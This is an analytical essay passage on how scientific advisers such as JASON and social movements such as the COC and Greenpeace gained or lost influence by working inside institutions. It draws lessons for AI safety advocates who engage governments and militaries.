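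The idea of using nuclear weapons came up again in February 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh, where North Vietnamese troops were besieging an American base.

Dyson and colleagues wrote in the report's first pages that military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would not be worth their political cost in Vietnam, and they described their result as confirming this opinion. This is the best reason to doubt that the report had much influence, since the United States would probably not have used the weapons without it. The report may have given McNamara better arguments against officers who disagreed, but nobody has produced a record of him using them.

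### The electronic barrier

At that meeting McNamara mostly wanted to discuss another idea from the same summer. Many JASON members were troubled by the bombing of North Vietnam, which seemed to go on forever without achieving much. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, asked McNamara on their behalf whether he would welcome their help finding a way out, and McNamara said yes.

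The JASON scientists criticized the bombing in their advice to McNamara and offered a possible substitute. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes a report by fifteen members which found that the bombing had caused very many casualties but had done little to reduce traffic on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of jungle routes to the South. The substitute was a barrier against infiltration, with wire and minefields across the coastal plain and, farther west in the mountains and Laos, sensors to detect noise, vibration, heat and metal. Computers at an air base in Thailand would use the sensor data to locate the enemy, and aircraft would attack.

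The scientists told John McNaughton, an assistant secretary who helped plan the war, that the figures on enemy losses and infiltration were too unreliable to show whether the strategy was working. This did not persuade him to rethink it. As Deitchman remembers it, McNaughton thought the study had failed because it had not proved that he was winning.

Frustrated with the bombing, McNamara approved the barrier in September 1966, although the scientists had told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success. The Pentagon then built parts of the barrier and kept bombing. Marvin Goldberger, JASON's first chairman, complained that the barrier had become an "add on, and not a substitute". According to Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), Kistiakowsky was devastated and quietly gave up government work.

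This is the clearest case of JASON influencing the war. Without the scientists, McNamara would probably not have had such a detailed plan to approve. But they had hoped to reduce the bombing, and instead they gave the Air Force a new way to find targets. They had offered the barrier in exchange for less bombing, but as advisers they had no way to hold McNamara to that condition, whereas a supplier could at least have tried to write it into a contract.

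JASON's barrier may also have had an unplanned benefit. Deitchman says the sensors were very useful at Khe Sanh, where they helped artillery and aircraft find the besieging troops and made nuclear weapons "redundant or superfluous". If so, the sensors may have done more to keep nuclear weapons out of the war than JASON's study of those weapons.

People still disagree about who designed the barrier. Deitchman recalls working out the basic scheme in one afternoon with five JASON members, three of whom he names. A 1973 article in *Science* traced the proposal to a Harvard law professor working with defense strategists and said that JASON had only endorsed it. Dyson attributed the work to a separate group, JASON East. These accounts may be partly compatible, since one person could have proposed the barrier and others designed it. Deitchman's account is the most detailed, and he was present, but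 he wrote it almost forty years later. By 1973, JASON's defenders also had good reason to want the idea attributed to someone else.

### The protests of 1972

The public learned of JASON's work on the Vietnam War in 1971, when the *New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war. The next summer several members went to Europe to lecture on physics. In June protesters at the Collège de France in Paris asked the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann to explain his work for JASON, and stopped his lecture when he refused. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early because Sidney Drell, another member, would not discuss his work for the group. In Trieste that September protesters occupied a lecture hall, and an attempt to move the meeting to a guarded building ended in clashes with the police.

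A radical group of scientists at Berkeley then published a booklet that named JASON's members. Harold Lewis, who had chaired JASON in 1966, accused them of exposing people to harassment, including anonymous calls that threatened the lives of children. The Berkeley scientists replied that the bombing and killing JASON had helped bring about justified printing the names.

A calmer exchange followed in letters and in the magazine *Physics Today*. Dyson said he had only advised against using nuclear weapons and was proud of it. Edwin Salpeter, an astronomer in the group, defended working with the military as the lesser evil if it helped avoid nuclear war. Goldberger blamed the Pentagon for misusing the barrier. Hans Bethe, who had helped design the atomic bomb, pointed to his work on arms control, which went back to the test ban talks of 1958.

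The critics answered that JASON's influence was an illusion, and that the Pentagon had instead influenced the physicists, who ended up recommending weapons that killed civilians. Their account fits the barrier better than Goldberger's defense does. The members could have foreseen that an army at war might use a new weapon alongside its old ones, and the barrier needed bombs even when it worked as they intended. But JASON's influence was real, though it helped the wrong side of the argument, so "illusion" isn't quite the right word. Dyson's defense is harder to dismiss, because he took part in the nuclear study and not in the barrier, but it relies on a success that nobody can confirm.

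Some of the critics had tried to influence the war from outside. The Italian physicist Marcello Cini and the French physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier had studied American bombs for the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry into war crimes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up in 1966. They reported that fragmentation bombs could not destroy concrete or steel and were mainly useful for killing people. Ienna and Turchetti credit the tribunal with forcing the Johnson administration to respond and adding to European opposition to the war. The tribunal did not stop the bombing either, so the war doesn't show that outsiders did better, though the Pentagon could not use the tribunal's findings to aim more bombs.

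### Ending nuclear tests

JASON has a stronger claim to influence over nuclear testing, although others had done much of the work before it reported. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that Congress passed a law in 1992 suspending American tests for nine months. The law allowed up to 15 more tests to address specific safety and reliability problems, and required the United States to stop testing by the end of September 1996 if other countries had stopped.

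In the spring of 1993 officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. She had no background in nuclear weapons and surprised her staff by saying she needed to learn more first. She invited the heads of the weapons laboratories to make their case in front of four outsiders. Two of them, von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert, doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. The laboratories did not seem to have a specific worry about any weapon's reliability, and the one new safety feature they proposed was for submarine missiles, but the Navy didn't want it.

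The two more established advisers leaned toward testing. Drell, who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, thought the tests were politically necessary to win the laboratories' support for a test ban treaty. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, wanted to let Britain test and thought the United States might as well test too.

O'Leary decided against the tests. The defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed with her, but President Clinton took her side. Von Hippel recalls that the director of one laboratory had told her, in effect, that the laboratories could accept this if they got as much money for not testing as for testing. They got the money when the White House set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program, which would now maintain the warheads through computer simulation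 and laboratory experiments. By 2019 spending was well above Cold War levels, even though the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent since the Cold War ended. Von Hippel thinks it unfair to blame all of the growth on the 1993 bargain. Still, the advisers got the outcome they wanted partly because the government paid the institutions that stood to lose.

In 1995, the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear explosions, and officials disagreed about how large a test it should still allow. The Pentagon wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons of TNT equivalent (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000 tons) if a serious problem appeared in an important weapon. Others in the government wanted to allow only explosions of a few pounds. In JASON's study of small tests, *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded that the existing weapons were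 safe and reliable, and that such tests would add little.

The 500-ton figure comes from how modern warheads work. They start with a fission explosion, which gets its full power when a little fusion gas ignites inside it. A test of about 500 tons is just large enough to show whether the gas ignites, so smaller tests provide little evidence of whether the weapon will work. But the main worry for the future was that parts would age and that their replacements would be slightly different. To check whether these changes caused problems, engineers would have to test the rebuilt weapons decade after decade, and a treaty that allowed this would not be a complete ban. A very serious flaw might require a test of more than 10,000 tons, which even a 500-ton limit would forbid. For that case, JASON recommended relying on a standard clause that lets a country leave a treaty when its supreme national interests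 are at stake.

The group finished its summary on August 3. The next day a senator quoted from it out of context to support spending $50 million on very small tests. Richard Garwin, who co-wrote the summary, recalls on a Federation of American Scientists page that the Energy Department then released all of it. A week later, Clinton announced in *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban.

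The decision matched JASON's advice closely, including its reliance on the withdrawal clause. But when Robert Bell, the White House official in charge of the issue, explained the decision to reporters, he gave other reasons and didn't mention JASON (*Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy*, White House, 1995). He said that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured the president they could maintain the weapons without tests. He also said that other countries were very unlikely to accept a 500-ton limit, and that France had just indicated it would accept zero. JASON's advice probably made it easier to choose a complete ban and harder for opponents to say that scientists were against it, but Clinton might well have made the same choice without it.

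The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed the ban, objected that Drell had supported the opposite conclusion as recently as 1992 and called his reason for changing position unclear. Part of the reason may be that in 1993 he argued that tests would help win votes for a treaty, while the 1995 study was about physics. His political judgement was reasonable, since the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and opponents based their case partly on uncertainty about the reliability of untested warheads.

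### Advice the sponsor did not want

Advisers fared much worse when they opposed something their sponsor badly wanted. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, asked its main scientific committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, chaired the committee, which unanimously advised against it. Oppenheimer thought the technology uncertain and the weapon unnecessary, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought it immoral because any imaginable use would kill huge numbers of civilians.

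President Truman decided in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb anyway. Holbrow (2006), in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, points out that secrecy laws kept the scientists who knew most about the weapon from arguing against it in public, or even before Congress. Supporters of the bomb also argued that someone else would build it. The physicist Eugene Wigner later wrote that someone would have invented it by 1960 even if Edward Teller, its leading advocate, had never been born. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, so Wigner was probably right, but his argument doesn't show that the United States gained by hurrying.

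Oppenheimer kept advising the government and looking for ways to make it less dependent on huge bombs. In 1951 he helped with Project Vista, a study that proposed small nuclear weapons for the Army to use in defending Europe. The Air Force, which was paying for the study, wanted the uranium and plutonium for its own bombers and refused to accept the report. Every copy was either destroyed or sent to the Pentagon, where it disappeared. Because the study was secret, the participants couldn't tell anyone what they had recommended.

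A year later many of the same people won a dispute with the Air Force over building a chain of radar stations across the Arctic to warn of Soviet bombers. The Air Force feared that the stations would take money from its own bombers. This time Lloyd Berkner, a physicist who supported the plan, took it directly to the State Department and a White House planning agency, and two well-known newspaper columnists wrote about the dispute. The study reached the National Security Council before the Air Force received it, and Truman ordered the first stations on the last day of 1952.

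Air Force officers supplied material for a magazine article that accused Oppenheimer and three colleagues of hijacking the study. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his work as an adviser. Many things counted against him at the hearing, including his left-wing associations before the war and his advice on the hydrogen bomb, which was among the charges. Resentment of scientists who tried to shape policy also played a significant part, according to Holbrow.

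The President's Science Advisory Committee later lost its access in a similar way. Eisenhower created the committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its members pushed him toward a ban on nuclear tests, and one of them, Jerome Wiesner, helped get a partial ban ratified under President Kennedy in 1963. Access to the president seems to have mattered a good deal in that effort. It mattered less under President Nixon, although he did renounce biological weapons in 1969.

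Garwin served on the committee while working for IBM. In 1969 he led a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger plane that the government was paying Boeing to develop. The review recommended ending the program's funding, but the White House kept the report secret and continued to ask Congress for the money. Garwin then testified against the plane before Congress, using public information, and in 1971 Congress stopped paying for it. He was one of many opponents, and people who worried about noise and cost might have won without him, but his testimony made it hard for the White House to suggest that its experts supported the plane.

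Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Bridger attributes this to the advisers who had publicly opposed him over the plane and missile defense. Its weaker successors drew more of their members from industry and the military, and administrations often expected them to approve decisions already made. Garwin's testimony may have lost scientists more influence than it gained them, though it is not obvious how much they had to lose, since the White House had already ignored his advice when he gave it privately. Some advisers avoid the risk by never disagreeing in public, which has its own drawbacks. Garwin stayed in JASON and helped write its report on testing 24 years after Congress stopped the plane.

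### The attempt to end JASON

In March 2019 the Pentagon canceled its plans for a new JASON contract, two days before the old one expired. It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies without a way to commission their own. An official told the Federation of American Scientists (2019) that he did not know the reason for the cancellation, and the responsible office refused to discuss it. According to the International Business Times' *Will Jason Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics' Contract?*, the Pentagon said it no longer needed the group's advice, but it told Defense News (2019) that it might still use JASON in future. Nobody has shown that a particular report caused the decision.

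Other parts of the government wanted JASON to continue. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that the agency in charge of nuclear warheads was planning three studies with the group, including one on how plutonium ages. The agency gave JASON a temporary contract in April, and the group delivered a report on plutonium that November.

Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON. The Pentagon extended the contract in January 2020 but requested no money for the group in its next budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Abides*. The sums were tiny by Pentagon standards, with an average of $6.6 million a year according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*.

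JASON now has about 70 members. A new contract in 2021 allowed for up to $47 million of work, and in March 2026 the Pentagon placed an order worth up to $7 million to support the group through February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for organizations that could manage JASON after the main contract expired in August. In its notice, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, it asks for a manager without conflicts of interest and describes the members' research as unbiased. The Pentagon was therefore planning to keep JASON going, although it had tried to drop the group in 2019 and Congress had at first given it little choice about continuing.

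### Why some advice worked

Advisers seem to do best when the person they are advising is undecided. O'Leary is the clearest example, because she asked for more information before she knew what it would be. The Navy was similarly open in 1950. It had just lost its main aircraft carrier program to budget cuts and wanted a bigger role, and it adopted every recommendation of a summer study on protecting ships that crossed the Atlantic. The Air Force, by contrast, already knew what it wanted when it received Project Vista. This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an official who took the advice must have been undecided. To predict their influence, advisers need evidence from before they give the advice, such as disagreement among senior officials or an unsettled budget.

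Officials find technical advice harder to dismiss, because they can't as easily say that their own judgement is just as good. Weinberg left ethics out for this reason. But advice that depends on a technical obstacle may no longer persuade anyone once the obstacle is removed. Oppenheimer's doubts about the hydrogen bomb became much less persuasive in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, while Fermi and Rabi's moral objection was as strong as before. The barrier was also a technical answer, and its designers lost control of it as soon as McNamara liked it.

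It is less clear that an outside income makes advice more successful. Nearly all of these advisers had one, including those who failed, so it can't explain why others succeeded. But it probably affected what they were willing to say. Garwin could oppose the president and still have a job at IBM. The laboratory directors of 1993 depended on the weapons budget, and by von Hippel's account their view of testing softened once they expected to keep the money. An AI researcher whose employer sells to the Pentagon is closer to the directors' position than to Garwin's, even if they sit on an independent board.

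Freedom to publish mattered most when the sponsor was hostile. A senator could misuse JASON's summary on testing for only a few hours, because the government released the full text the same day. The Air Force could suppress Project Vista because it controlled every copy, but not the radar plan, which Berkner had taken elsewhere. Publication may not be necessary when the sponsor is sympathetic. McNamara could have followed the advice on nuclear weapons in Vietnam without anyone outside the government knowing it existed.

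In nearly every case where advisers beat a determined agency, they also had help from someone with power over it. Truman overruled the Air Force on the radar line, and Clinton overruled his defense secretary in 1993. Congress stopped the supersonic plane and saved JASON. Access to one agency therefore appears to be much less useful than access to several parts of a government that can disagree with each other. Kidder, for example, knew the weapons from working inside a laboratory and had written reports for members of Congress who wanted a test ban.

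These cases are not a fair sample of scientific advice, since so much of it remains secret. The public knows about the barrier because someone leaked the Pentagon Papers, and about the nuclear study because a small research institute waited 19 years for the Pentagon to answer its request. JASON wrote an unclassified report on satellites in 2018, and the government classified it after someone asked to see it. Agencies have a reason to hide advice they regret ignoring. But good advice may also leave no trace if an official drops a bad idea because of it. In 2008 JASON told intelligence officials that proposals to use high-frequency gravitational waves were "fundamentally wrong" and that the waves could not threaten national security. Dozens of similar reports may have saved the government from wasting money or doing something dangerous, but members who know of them can't cite them to defend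 their work.

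## What social movements gained and lost by going inside

The physicists who advised the Pentagon had little to bargain with except good arguments. Social movements usually have more, because their members can vote, strike, sue and boycott. Movements have also dealt with institutions often enough for researchers to count the results, so they are a good test of the fear that a challenger gives up its aims in exchange for access.

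### Fifty-three protest groups

In the best-known count of what movements won, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that challenged an opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994) explains the two measures Gamson used to score each group. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the challenge or its aftermath.

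Together, the two measures give four outcomes:

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponent did not accept the group | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation, which Gamson defines as acceptance without new advantages, was rare. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 groups that opponents never accepted. These figures count against the view that challengers normally give up their aims when they gain access.

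Gamson's results don't show that access produced the gains. An employer who has decided to give in to a strike will often recognize the union and raise wages in the same contract. Critics of Gamson point out that a large share of the sample were trade unions, and recognition was much of what they were fighting for. The two measures also don't show whether a group reduced its demands before its opponent accepted it. A group that asked for a great deal, settled for a little and then got it could be counted as having won a full response.

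Gamson found that centralized, bureaucratic groups succeeded more often. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross later reanalyzed his published data and found that these features helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. Institutions prefer to deal with organizations that have a clear leader, but they don't necessarily concede more to them.

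*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy an established group usually failed, and that groups with many strong allies did better than groups fighting alone. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that groups succeeded when a national crisis occurred, and that neither their organization nor their tactics affected success.

Another problem with treating the 53 groups as separate cases is that one group's success may depend on another's. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s wanted the government to pay every American over 60 a pension of $200 a month. It never got that plan, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. More moderate reformers, some of them working for the government, wrote the law that Congress passed. A count that scores each group alone can't measure how much the moderates' success depended on Townsend's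 followers.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's *Poor People's Movements* (1977) makes the strongest case against going inside. They studied four movements of poor Americans, including the civil rights and welfare rights movements, and concluded that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions that need their cooperation. In their account, movement leaders tend to build formal organizations instead, and seek money and recognition from elites to sustain them. Elites provide these only as long as the organization keeps its members quiet, so the movement gives up disruption, its one source of power, in return for support that elites can withdraw.

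Gamson's results partly agree with Piven and Cloward's, because groups that used strikes, boycotts or other disruptive tactics succeeded more often than average. Their argument probably applies best to people who have nothing to offer an institution except to stop disrupting it. A safety-focused AI company is in a different position because it has a product the institution wants.

### When the state needs what the movement wants

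In *Green States and Social Movements* (2003), John Dryzek and four co-authors compare the environmental movements of the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway to explain why some movements gain from access and others don't. They argue that every state must do a few things to survive: keep order, protect itself against other states, raise revenue, keep the economy growing and keep the public's consent. A movement gains from entering the state when it can tie its main aim to one of these tasks. Otherwise officials may give its leaders seats on committees, but the state's core decisions won't change.

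The theory draws on older history. Merchants and manufacturers gained a share of power when states needed their taxes. Workers gained the welfare state when governments feared losing the consent of the poor. American environmentalists had a similar opportunity around 1970, when the Nixon administration faced huge protests against the Vietnam War and badly needed a popular cause. Within about a year the country had an Environmental Protection Agency and a strong Clean Air Act.

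Norway gave environmental groups public money and a place in policy-making, and the groups became moderate and professional, with few active members. West Germany excluded activists in the 1970s, and they built a large movement with its own research institutes and eventually a political party. That movement had more bargaining power when governments later became willing to listen. Early inclusion can therefore prevent a movement from developing the strength it would have built outside.

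This theory is easy to fit to any result, because whenever a movement wins, someone can always find a state need that its aim served. Activists can also create the connection between their aim and a state need by argument, as environmentalists did when they persuaded governments that cleaner factories would be more efficient. The book follows only one kind of movement, in four rich democracies. Reformers can still use the theory before going inside, to check whether their aim serves a state need.

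For AI, it suggests that people who work with a military to make its systems reliable will have an easier time than people who try to get the military to use those systems less. A commander doesn't want a drone that mistakes a friendly truck for a tank, or a model that an enemy can trick, so better testing and security help the military do what it already has to do. But many officials see a rule against analyzing purchased data about Americans in bulk, or against building a certain weapon at all, as a loss of national security. Insiders who want both reliability and restraint may therefore achieve only reliability, and more reliable systems may then encourage the military to use AI more widely.

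Some kinds of restraint fit a military's needs. No army wants a machine to start a war that its government did not choose, so limits on automated escalation should be easier to win than limits on surveillance. A government can also come to need restraint to keep the public's consent, as it came to need clean air in 1970, but that depends mostly on people outside the institution.

### The Dutch organization that took the ministry's money

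The COC, a Dutch gay and lesbian organization founded in 1946, kept most of its aims through years of dependence on the government. *Strategic Tradeoffs* (Davidson, 2018) uses thousands of pages of archives to trace the COC's dealings with Dutch ministries from 1986 to 1994.

In June 1982, counter-protesters attacked a gay and lesbian demonstration in Amersfoort. The COC responded by sending the prime minister a brief with more than 70 proposals. These included prosecuting antigay violence, giving residence permits to foreign partners, allowing unmarried couples to inherit from each other and covering homosexuality in sex education. A junior minister eventually explained that the government had been slow to reply because it, like the rest of society, had to get used to homosexuality.

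The first policy paper came out in 1986. The COC gave the ministries expertise they lacked, and in return it got a subsidy and a say in policy. The basic subsidy grew from about 399,000 guilders in 1986 to 657,000 in 1991. By August 1992, the government had met or at least addressed most of the 1983 demands. The main exceptions concerned adoption, insemination, and what religious schools taught and whom they employed.

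The main thing the COC gave up for this was control over its organization. In 1989 the ministry in charge made further funding conditional on the COC hiring a director, whose salary the ministry would pay. Until then, a board elected by the members had run the organization. That year some members warned that subsidies would put them "on the leash of the government" and that the money might later disappear. In 1992 the ministry cut the subsidy by 25 percent. The COC lobbied parliament and sued, but both efforts failed.

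The ministry also told the gay and lesbian groups it funded to move into one building and share one subsidy address. The COC received the money and divided it among them. A representative of another group complained that nine organizations now looked like chapters of the COC. So the arrangement left the COC with less power relative to the government but more relative to its own allies.

Davidson tested five definitions of co-optation and found that the COC met none of them. It had not become less radical, though it had always been fairly moderate. Its goals did not shift, and it kept achieving them. It still organized protests and lobbied while running projects for the government. It chose to work with ministries because of the Amersfoort attack, before any of them paid it to.

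These findings are convincing about the aims that the COC wrote down in 1983, but they are weaker evidence about aims it might have adopted later. A list fixed in 1983 can't show whether the board held back later demands because the ministry would have disliked them. Dutch attitudes were also changing, so some of the policies might have come anyway.

The case fits Dryzek's theory quite well. Every state has to protect its citizens from violence, and the Ministry of Justice began with that. The COC largely failed in its demands about religious schools, which conflicted with those schools' constitutional autonomy. In 1988 the COC's board told members that if the COC did not work on the policy, politicians and civil servants would not either. AI companies rarely make this argument. Companies that sell to the Pentagon usually argue the reverse, that somebody else would do the work.

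### Greenpeace and Coca-Cola's refrigerators

Greenpeace takes no money from companies or governments, so it dealt with Coca-Cola on very different terms. The dispute was about hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that manufacturers adopted in the 1990s to replace refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but the most common one warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

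Greenpeace developed an alternative to HFCs before it campaigned against Coca-Cola for using them. In the early 1990s it worked with engineers and a struggling East German manufacturer on a household refrigerator that used hydrocarbons instead. The large German manufacturers had said that such a design was unsafe or impractical, but they soon copied it. In 2000 Coca-Cola was sponsoring the Sydney Olympics, which the organizers had advertised as green, and Greenpeace ran a campaign that parodied the company's advertising. Within weeks Coca-Cola promised to move away from HFCs in new equipment by the 2004 Athens Games.

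After that, the two sides cooperated. Coca-Cola, Unilever and McDonald's founded a group in 2004 to promote natural refrigerants, with support from Greenpeace and the UN's environment program. The change took much longer than Coca-Cola had promised, and in 2009 the company set a new deadline of 2015 for all its new coolers and vending machines. Greenpeace's campaign probably helped bring about the quick promise in 2000, but European governments were also restricting HFCs, so Greenpeace can't take all the credit for the later changes.

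Greenpeace remained free to criticize Coca-Cola after their agreement on refrigerators, and in 2017 it began a campaign against the company over plastic bottles. It could do so because it had no subsidy to lose and the agreement never required it to approve of the company in general. Changing the refrigerant was also unusually easy to separate from Coca-Cola's business, since customers don't care which gas cools their drinks. An AI company that asks a military to give up a capability is asking for a change much closer to the military's purpose.

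### Feminists on the government payroll

Federal employees helped plan the 1967 picket of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and in August 1968 the Commission ruled against separate columns of job ads for men and women. It is hard to say how much the insiders contributed, since feminists had also demonstrated in New York, Atlanta, Chicago and San Francisco.

Banaszak argues that such insiders helped create feminist organizations and won policy changes that would have been harder for outsiders to get alone. President Kennedy, by contrast, was an ally who set up a commission on the status of women partly because he wanted women's votes, and partly because his party wanted to avoid the Equal Rights Amendment, which its union supporters opposed.

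Going inside also narrowed what the movement could win. Some women could get senior government jobs much more easily than others, so the insiders were not typical of the movement, and Banaszak thinks this affected which policies the government adopted. Discrimination kept most Black Americans out of such jobs, so the civil rights movement had fewer insiders in the 1960s. AI safety insiders may also be atypical of their movement, because a defense agency will hire people who can get a security clearance and are willing to work on weapons.

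Research from other countries suggests that insiders can stay loyal to a movement, though not comfortably. *Movement Institutions* (Bereni and Revillard, 2018) reviews studies of Australian feminists who joined the bureaucracy in the 1970s. These officials were legally accountable to the government, but habit and friendship also tied them to the women's movement, and activists often suspected them of putting the bureaucracy first. A comparison of government agencies for women's rights in 13 countries found that some took up the movement's aims and changed how officials debated an issue. Others took up the same aims but changed nothing, changed the debate in a direction the movement had not asked for, or took no position. Overall, the agencies helped bring women and their demands into policy-making.

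Mary Katzenstein's *Faithful and Fearless* (1998) compares feminists inside the US military with feminists inside the Catholic Church. Women in the military could appeal to courts and Congress, and they concentrated on equal careers. Women in the Church had no court to appeal to, and they became more radical, questioning the institution's hierarchy and teaching. The military women won far more, partly because the armed forces needed recruits after the draft ended in 1973. But these women mostly asked to take part on equal terms, and rarely challenged how the military used force. A defense agency's own needs will probably be less helpful to someone who joins it to limit what it does with AI.

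### Do radicals help moderates?

Outside pressure might help insiders by making them look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect, and the best-known evidence for it is Herbert Haines's (1984) study of the outside income of leading civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate groups received much more from foundations, corporations and other outsiders as younger groups turned to sit-ins and later to Black Power. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* gives the example of the NAACP, the oldest of the large groups, which officials in the Deep South had treated as dangerously radical in the 1950s. Contributions to it rose tenfold over several years after more confrontational groups appeared in the early 1960s.

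Haines's evidence is only suggestive, because so much else happened in those years. Donors saw police attack peaceful marchers on television, and they may have given to the NAACP out of sympathy for the whole movement rather than fear of its radicals. Donations also don't measure influence. According to the textbook, moderates became more ambitious during this period, which makes it harder to argue that the new donors bought their restraint.

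Experiments can isolate the effect of radicals on support for moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, while the description of another group in the same movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

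A field study found something similar on a smaller scale. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that the news had not reached, so something else that week could have caused part of this small rise.

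Other studies found that radicals harm their own cause. A survey was under way in 2016 when a protest by Spain's anti-austerity movement turned violent. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after the violence and found that support for the movement fell by about 12 percentage points. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or end occupations between 1900 and 2006. An armed group fighting for the same cause did not, on average, make a campaign more likely to succeed, and it tended to reduce the number of people who took part.

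These results conflict less than they appear to, because the Spanish study measured support for the movement that had become violent, while the British one measured support for a separate group. Radicals may help moderates who are clearly distinct from them and hurt those whom the public confuses with them. The type of radicalism also matters. *What makes a protest movement successful*, by Ozden and Glover, finds some evidence that a nonviolent radical flank helps, but rates it as weaker than the evidence for nonviolence and large numbers of protesters. Ozden also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

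Whether the public already agrees with the cause may also matter. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69 percent of experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high awareness and high support, but only 30 percent thought so when awareness was high and support was low. Rules for AI probably belong in the first group, but a halt to AI development may not, especially among the officials who would have to order it.

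Almost all of this evidence concerns public opinion or donations. No experiment has tested what an insider wants to know, which is whether seeing a protest makes an official more likely to accept a clause he previously rejected. The official might as easily conclude that everyone who worries about AI is a nuisance.

### The same dispute inside AI safety

Until recently, most people in AI safety worked as insiders at AI companies, think tanks and government offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with some results, including parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump has since canceled the order, and the EU has delayed much of the Act.

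In a 2026 essay, Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), defends insider work that outsiders rarely see. Such work, which includes private memos for individual policymakers, makes up about 70 percent of what CeSIA does. Charbel writes that many newcomers treat a meeting as their only chance and arrive with urgent talking points, which can work but can also damage the relationship. He recommends finding out what the official is working on that month and helping with it, even if it has little to do with AI catastrophe. Months later, the official may call with a question about AI catastrophe and will be more willing to listen.

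This advice depends on which part of government holds power. In France, Charbel argues, two or three people in the executive branch matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament. Parliament matters more in Britain, because ministers come from it and must keep its support. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on advanced AI, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. But relying on a few officials is risky, according to the essay, because an election can remove them all at once.

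Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that Charbel measures success largely by counting how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the institution has shaped the adviser's proposals. This objection is serious because the easiest way for an organization to raise its count is to ask for less.

A commenter who works in French AI policy argued that mistakes in private briefings go uncorrected because nobody outside the room sees them, whereas people criticize a public campaign's mistakes and it may improve. If only three or four officials matter, one clumsy organization can also make them unwilling to listen to anyone else. The commenter added that trusted advisers have a reason not to bring up anything disturbing, and wanted insiders to explain their actual reasoning openly instead of offering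 political cover.

Charbel accepts some of this, writing in the essay that an adviser who never explains the real risks will become a sycophant, and that insiders and outsiders are both necessary. CeSIA also uses public opinion in its private work. It commissioned a poll in which French people favored "red lines" for AI by about nine to one, which it can use to show an official that a proposal is politically safe. The poll is useful only because the public already holds that view, which campaigners and the press may have helped to form.

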